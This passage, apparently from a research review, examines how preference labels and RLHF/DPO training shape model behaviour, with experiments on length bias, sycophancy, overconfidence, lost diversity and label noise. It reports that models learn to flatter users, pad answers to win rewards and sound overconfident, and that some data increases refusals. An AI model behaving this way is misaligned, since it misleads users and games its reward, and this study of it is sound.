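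The formula covers only the step from scores to policy. A pattern that appears in both the labels and the tuned model can come from something else, such as supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. To show that the labels caused the pattern, researchers have to change the labels, the reward or the strength of training and check whether the policy changes.

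### Chat: longer answers

Singhal and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on length, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023. They trained a policy with PPO on each of three datasets, then repeated the training with the reward model replaced by a formula that scored responses highest at a chosen length. OpenAI language models judged the trained policies' responses against the starting model's.

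| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-based answers (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical answers (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone produced nearly all of the improvement that the judges saw. The judges may favor long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the improvement. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length formula averaged only 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but they won just 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the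 policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

In their experiments, the formula predicted the direction of a change better than its size. Tripling η should have cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT, the increase fell from 130 tokens to 20, which is a larger drop than predicted, while on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38.

DPO can also lengthen responses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO's loss function is part of the cause. DPO's implied score for a response is the sum of the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities. If training makes each token 1 percent more likely, a 300-token response gains about 3 points and a 100-token response gains about 1, whatever their quality.

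To test this, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 percent before training, 51.0 percent after training on the first subset and 40.6 percent after training on the second. When they repeated the second run with a loss that compares the same number of tokens from both responses, the model scored 49.7 percent. Both runs used the same labels, so the original loss function caused most of the drop.

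A smaller experiment on HH-RLHF also suggests that long responses aren't necessary to satisfy the labels. After DPO, Pythia 2.8B wrote about 250 tokens per response and beat its starting version 74 percent of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. When Lu and colleagues also trained it to imitate the chosen responses, it wrote 41 tokens per response and won 86 percent of the time.

DPO doesn't always make newer models' responses much longer, although Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that DPO models write responses almost twice as long as those in their training data. DPO on UltraFeedback lengthened Tulu 2's responses from 262 to 372 tokens, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's only went from 421 to 422. Meta had already put the Llama model through preference training, which may have lengthened its responses earlier.

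### Opinions and feedback: agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. In a regression on HH-RLHF's labels, Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Some kinds of sycophancy also grow stronger after RLHF. But in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out that this evidence is mostly observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

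They work out when training should increase sycophancy. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/η) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over those that correct the user. Training to the optimum then changes the probability of agreement by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and η is 0.1. Training will then raise a model's rate of agreement from 30 percent to 54 percent, but a model that started at 1 percent will stay below 3 percent. Training mostly strengthens behavior that the starting model already shows fairly often, so a model that is sure of its facts is largely protected from this shift toward agreement.

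The strength of training can even change whether a model learns to agree with users or correct them. Suppose agreeing responses all score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, scores 5. Gentle training increases agreement because its average score is higher, at 1 versus 0.5. Strong training favors the highest-scoring responses, so excellent corrections become the most common.

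Even when most labels favor agreement over correction, the reward model may not give agreeing responses a higher average score. Suppose agreeing responses win 60 percent of the time in 90 percent of pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the other 10 percent, where the agreeing response is terrible. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a slightly lower average score than correcting ones, because the model must score the terrible responses very low to fit their 1 percent win rate.

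Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. The responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

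To test how optimizing for these scores affects behavior, the researchers generated several responses with another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. Only the strength of selection changed, so this is causal evidence that selecting for higher scores changes behavior. But the researchers didn't change any labels, so they can't show that annotators' preferences caused the reward models' mistakes. The instruction to agree may also have made responses more encouraging or assertive, and the reward models may have been rewarding that tone.

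A version of Llama 3 trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. That fits the theory, although comparing two existing models doesn't isolate the cause.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels favor agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because annotators then reward answers that match their own misconceptions. HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena all collect labels this way. Researchers could test the conjecture by having other people relabel the same pairs.

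### Factual questions: confidence

Both HH-RLHF's labels and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalize admissions of doubt, so a policy trained on either should learn to sound more certain than it is.

To test directly whether optimization raises a model's stated confidence, Lamparth and colleagues trained a fairly recent model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on UltraFeedback with a reward model from the Skywork series. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and repeated the training with four random seeds. The model's stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions both stayed at their starting levels. Confidence rose only when the researchers added a length penalty.

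Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests one possible reason. If the starting model hardly ever expresses doubt, training has little doubt to remove. Meta had already tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which may have had this effect. Results from one small model and one reward model can't rule out overconfidence elsewhere. But for now, the claim that preference labels cause overconfidence rests on matching patterns, and the policy experiment doesn't support it.

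### Creative writing: typical text

Ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, and it may tell the same joke each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference labels are partly responsible, because annotators favor text that feels familiar. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that an untuned language model gives it, and assume that

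r = true quality + α × log π₀(response)

Substituting this into the formula for the optimized policy gives

π(response) ∝ π₀(response)^(1 + α/η) × exp(true quality / η)

When several responses are equally good, any positive α makes the most typical one even more likely. This especially affects jokes and stories, because many different ones can be equally good.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs in the first HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They got 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model supplied the probabilities. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time. In UltraFeedback, the chosen response was the more typical one in 57 to 60 percent of pairs, but this is only weak evidence about human taste because GPT-4 wrote the labels and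 the comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed.

The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total, so the estimate has to be adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, an α of 0.57 and an η of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, and a joke that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes about 100 times as likely. After the adjustment, the exponent for jokes of 20 tokens is about 1.3, and the more typical joke becomes only about 2.4 times as likely. For a story of 500 tokens, the exponent is barely above 1. The argument explains why variety could shrink, but the measured preference may be too weak to explain how much it does.

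Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured variety at each stage of training in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. They asked for several continuations of the same poem and scored how much the results differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 45.4 for the untuned model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning removed more than half of the original variety before the model saw any preference pairs, and DPO roughly halved what was left.

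In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated this type of analysis with Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after every training stage. They compared its Think version, which reasons before answering, with its Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows the change in variety over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the untuned model's variety.

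| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct both ended up with about a third of the original variety, but they lost the rest at different stages. Think's fine-tuning examples came from two other models, and after fine-tuning it had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and it lost much more variety during DPO. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model.

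On story prompts, 16 responses from the untuned model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from each tuned version contained about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the tuned stories to the untuned ones in more than 97 percent of comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

Other recent work makes it hard to attribute these patterns to the preference labels alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Nobody has traced such a pattern to a typicality preference in the labels. Doing so would require training the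 same model on pairs in which the chosen response is no more typical than the rejected one.

The model may not have lost the variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems at once, each with its probability, variety after DPO was about 30 instead of 10.8. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem, but they tested a very different change, switching off the model's reasoning.

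### What a change of dataset does to the policy

Experiments that change the data but keep the model and method fixed give the clearest evidence that a dataset shapes a policy. Chehbouni and colleagues ran such an experiment on harmful requests and found that adding the harmless half of HH-RLHF sharply increased refusals. Outside safety, the effects are usually smaller and less consistent. The table shows Lu and colleagues' results before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

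| Test | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.6% → 43.4% | 75.1% → 75.6% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 37.2% → 43.2% | 49.4% → 51.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PiQA) | 81.4% → 81.7% | 80.7% → 81.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 55.5% → 56.1% | 63.9% → 64.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 33.8% → 39.7% | 36.5% → 40.4% |

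UltraFeedback helped most with following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions, and hardly changed what the models knew. This makes sense because GPT-4 rated responses for instruction-following and truthfulness, and a few tens of thousands of comparisons can't teach a model much history or biology. But the TruthfulQA gains are weak evidence, because UltraFeedback includes questions from that benchmark and training on code alone can also raise the score.

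The gains were also smaller for Llama 3 on four of the five tests. A model that has already been extensively tuned has less to learn from a public dataset, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from older models to current ones.

### What random errors do to the policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for a perfect annotator to label pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of responses to prompts from HH-RLHF's helpful half, then deliberately introduced errors into a chosen share of the labels. They trained T5-Large, an older model with 770 million parameters, on these labels with DPO and used the same reward model to compare it with its starting version.

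When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45 percent of labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. With 50 percent wrong, it did slightly worse than before training.

The formula for the optimized policy predicts a curve like this. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the two responses in each pair differ by one standard deviation, and the better one always wins unless the pair's label is wrong. With η at 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, the tuned model should beat its starting version 98 percent of the time when 20 percent of labels are wrong. The win rate falls to 88 percent when 30 percent of labels are wrong, 72 percent when 40 percent are, and 50 percent when half are.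 Optimization enlarges whatever correct preference remains in the labels, so noise does little harm until that preference has almost vanished.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error. In one, every label was equally likely to be wrong, and in the other two, errors were more common when the responses were close in quality. All three did about the same damage at the same error rate. None of them favored a particular feature, such as length or agreement with the user. The experiment therefore supports the optimistic view of random errors but doesn't test shortcuts, which optimization enlarges in the same way as a correct preference. Raising η didn't reduce the damage from noise and sometimes made the results worse.

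## Whether cleaning, correction or personalization removes the patterns

Optimization amplifies shortcuts along with correct preferences, so developers have a reason to deal with shortcuts before training. They can clean the data, remove a surface feature's effect on the score or personalize the model, depending on what they think the labels measure. Researchers have tried all three, usually using other models to evaluate the results.

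### Cleaning the labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each original dataset and each cleaned version, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses.

Some methods use GPT-4o to find suspicious pairs, and others use a committee of six public reward models or reward models trained on the dataset itself. A few ignore the label and select pairs by other criteria, such as prompt complexity. Several methods have one version that removes suspicious pairs and another that reverses their labels. The table shows the average reward for seven of the 13 methods, and higher numbers are better within each column.

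| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
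| Reverse labels that GPT-4o rejects | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs with the lowest score gap | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejects was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the reward on all four datasets. Eight methods helped on HH-RLHF but only three on UltraFeedback, which fits other evidence that HH-RLHF has noisier labels.

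Removing pairs worked better than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer 2 pairs that the committee had rejected. Many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests that left out necessary information. Reversing the label on such a pair replaces one arbitrary choice with another. PRISM participants also gave inconsistent ratings to greetings. Both findings support the view that some labels reflect no real preference.

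Cleaning can help without correcting any labels. Keeping only the most complex prompts, whatever their labels, improved the HH-RLHF model more than removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected. Some results are also hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that the whole committee rejected roughly halved the reward, but removing a larger set that included all of those labels raised it by a third, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

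The best method also raised rewards with other training algorithms, in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Its gains were less consistent across four other base models. It helped all four with HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only two with UltraFeedback and one with HelpSteer 2.

GPT-4o's verdicts were more favorable to cleaning than the reward scores were. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a win-or-tie rate above 50 percent, including the ten that lowered the reward. But this measure counts ties in favor of the cleaned data, so a model trained on that data would also score above 50 percent if it were only as good as the other model. People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on only 50 HH-RLHF examples, and Yeh and Li report that the two agreed closely. As with the earlier cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the results may partly show that models prefer data selected by other models.

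### Errors that depend on the pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep suspicious pairs and estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. They use the label-flip formula, but the error rate for each pair depends on the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is and how the policy scores them. A pair with an error rate of 0.5 has no effect on training, and at higher rates training favors the rejected response.

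The method worked well on planted errors. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, Llama 3.1 8B ranked 65.0 percent of test pairs correctly after ordinary DPO and 78.9 percent with the new method. But Xu and colleagues generated the errors from the same kinds of features that their method uses to find them. When they trained the smaller Pythia 1B on UltraFeedback without planted errors, the new method raised accuracy from DPO's 68.2 percent to 73.1 percent, but the win rate of the model's responses barely changed (66.9 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for DPO).

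The method also can't represent a preference for longer responses, because it uses the size of the length gap between two responses but ignores which one won. It can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that the errors favor the longer response.

In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) treat the labels as a mixture of the preference they want and several biased ones, so their method can represent the direction of a bias. They first train the model to show each bias, such as excessive length, when a special marker appears in the prompt. In the main training, they push the model's ordinary behavior away from its behavior with the marker. The method needs a set of examples for every bias, so it can't remove one that nobody has noticed.

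One test of the method used UltraFeedback with an artificial length bias in 30 percent of the data. The method's responses averaged 363 tokens and beat the starting model's 49 percent of the time, compared with 407 tokens and 36 percent for DPO. A simpler method that assumes a constant error rate won 57 percent of the time, with responses averaging 450 tokens. GPT-4 judged the responses and may have rewarded the extra length, so these results can't establish which method produced better answers.

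### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched for biased labels with the help of a small set of trusted comparisons. An influence function estimates how much the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the pair's loss)

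The gradients measure how each loss changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means the pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

To look for length bias, researchers used trusted comparisons in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. They reversed about 7 percent of the labels in a sample of HH-RLHF's helpful half to favor longer responses. The method detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80. For planted labels that favored flattery or agreement, the AUC was 0.71. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted examples from HelpSteer 2, the AUC fell to 0.62.

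Min and colleagues also applied the method to HH-RLHF's original labels and had people check the 100 most suspicious ones. The checkers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong, close to the 15 percent that Gemini flagged as faulty in its random sample. The method is therefore good at choosing labels for a person to recheck, but automatically reversing all 100 would have fixed 47 wrong labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

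The trusted set also determines what counts as a bias. If every preferred response in it is short, the method will flag even labels from annotators who sincerely wanted more detail.

### Removing length from the score

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the reward. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each token. A regression-based correction first estimates how much the score rises with length, then subtracts that amount:

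corrected score = score − g × length

Both approaches treat every prompt alike, although people want long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. Suppose a reward model has learned the length preferences that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena. Its length coefficient is 0.39 on an average prompt, 0.65 on a prompt that calls for more length and 0.13 on one that calls for less. Subtracting 0.39 everywhere removes the average preference for length, but it leaves 0.26 on the prompt that calls for more length and −0.26 on the one that calls for less. The reward model still favors long answers to some prompts and now favors short answers to others.

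An adaptive correction lets g depend on the prompt. It is hard to decide how much length each prompt deserves, because a regression on the labels can't separate raters' wish for detail from their use of length as a shortcut for judging quality. A developer could pad answers to different kinds of prompt and remove only the reward that the padding earns. Users' own requests could also help, since PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less.

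Lamparth and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they re-tested a correction published by Huang and colleagues, which adjusts scores for length by subtracting a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Across five reward models and many general requests, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five favored longer responses. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several responses lowered quality on general requests for two reward models and raised it for two others.

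### When one bias replaces another

In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the model's stated confidence rose only when they penalized length. This is the clearest warning about length penalties. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 4 or 8. The table compares no penalty with λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
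| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. A developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They suggest that expressing doubt takes words, so the penalty discourages it, and that reward models already favor confident answers.

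Everything else stayed the same, so the penalty caused both changes, but the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have removed useful content. The penalty was severe, since a response 34 tokens longer lost 2.7 points, enough to cancel a 94-to-6 preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. A milder penalty might do less harm, and larger models might respond differently.

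A length penalty could also encourage models to side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, the trained Llama model showed no significant change on a test for sycophancy.

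### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response. The result of training also depends on which features occur together in the starting model's responses, and the test set may not contain those responses.

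A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 points too many for each standard deviation of length, and a developer removes exactly this amount. Training uses an η of 0.1. If features are normally distributed and the score adds them up, the correction changes the trained model's average on any other feature by

−(0.2 / 0.1) × correlation of that feature with length

where the correlation is measured in the starting model's responses. The table applies this to four starting models, with changes in standard deviations.

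| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 | Success |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the test scores are too. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare their responses, including on features the correction didn't target. Even then, they can only rule out new biases in the features they measured.

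Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the re-tests. Another 12 reported better responses from a trained or optimized policy but didn't check enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's responses improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

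These corrections did not necessarily all fail. The standard is strict, and a developer may accept slightly more confidence in exchange for much better answers. But the same gap affects some of the more encouraging results on preference data, because researchers tested both the reversal of Arena's votes against refusals and the retraining against jargon and vagueness on fixed sets of responses.

### Personalization in PRISM and Arena

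Two analyses seem to disagree about how much a developer gains from knowing the user. In one, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a PRISM participant would rate higher. A shared model given no information about the participant was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while adding demographic information lowered it by 0.55. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

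Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that generates responses from ten chatbots and shows the user the best one. They compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chatbot with the highest average appeal. The service won 54 percent of the time when it chose by the prompt and the average user's tastes, and 65 percent when it also considered the individual user's tastes.

The two results differ partly because the simulated service uses each user's exact tastes, whereas Chen and colleagues had to estimate them from a median of six conversations per participant. Their estimates from one half of a participant's conversations were almost unrelated to those from the other half, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations with realistic differences in taste gave a correlation of only 0.04 for length, so a correlation this low doesn't rule out real differences. By the standard formula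 for how reliability increases with more data, a developer would need roughly 60 conversations per person before half of the variation in these estimates reflected real differences.

In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the service's win rate fell from 65 to 60 percent when it had to learn tastes from 40 choices. Even the 60 percent figure assumes that tastes persist, which the Arena data can't confirm. If Arena users' wishes change between conversations as much as PRISM participants' did, the service would learn less from past choices than the simulation predicts.

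The tasks differ too. Arena users disagree most about links, emoji and tables, but only 4 percent of responses have links and 6 percent have tables. Knowing that someone likes tables rarely helps predict which of two given responses they will choose. It helps more when a service can search ten responses for a table or ask a chatbot to add one. PRISM's responses were also so short that participants had little chance to express such tastes.

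Generating ten responses to show one takes a lot of compute. When the service had to pick a chatbot before seeing any responses, using the prompt and 40 past choices, its win rate fell to 54 percent. Describing the user's tastes to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt did much better, with a predicted win rate of 68 percent. But links accounted for 42 percent of the gain from these instructions, and the simulation counts a link in a response's favor whether or not the link works. Personalization can therefore strengthen a shortcut by giving each user more of the features that sway their choices.

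### Personalized models tested on people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on the people whose preferences they had used. Two years after PRISM, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model, and the second had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. They trained the fourth on the same ratings but also learned a numerical profile of each participant, which the model received along with the prompt.

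Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but training with individual profiles improved only marginally on pooled training. This result is closer to Chen and colleagues' findings than to the simulated gains from Arena. The profiles may have been poor because each participant had supplied little data, or tastes may have changed in two years. Describing participants in the prompt did worse than training, although a similar method produced large gains in the Arena simulation. The simulated instructions stated each user's exact tastes, whereas these descriptions contained demographics or a summary written by GPT-4o.

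Training on PRISM also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short evaluations, but warned that the traits could cause harm over time. Personalization didn't remove the patterns that pooled training introduces.

### Separate rewards for separate domains

A developer who can't learn much about each user can still usually tell a coding request from a medical one. A separate reward model for each domain, or one model with different weights for each, could stop a preference for long chat answers from affecting code. Several experiments test parts of this idea. Driss and colleagues improved predictions for mathematics, science and coding by giving more weight to the Arena votes that helped in those domains. Franzone and colleagues' legal training pairs made a model better at judging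 whether answers followed their sources.

The prompt-based service in the Arena simulation comes closer to testing prompt-specific weights, and its gains were small. Its win rate was 56 percent when it chose among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54 percent when it chose among ten different chatbots. Knowing the prompt therefore did little to make switching chatbots worthwhile. But Fradkin and colleagues summarized each prompt with only three scores, which may miss differences between topics such as medicine and travel. They also changed which response the user saw, not how a model was trained.

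None of these experiments trained a pooled reward model and separate domain models on the same labels, tuned a policy with each, and checked whether length, confidence and correctness changed differently by domain. Yeh and Li report their cleaning results by dataset, not by domain, so they don't provide this comparison either. A fair comparison would have to account for each domain having less data than the pooled set.

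Training a separate reward model for each domain can keep one domain's preferences from affecting another, but it can't correct errors within a domain. If annotators prefer confident but wrong medical answers, a medical reward model will learn that preference more faithfully than a model trained on all domains together.
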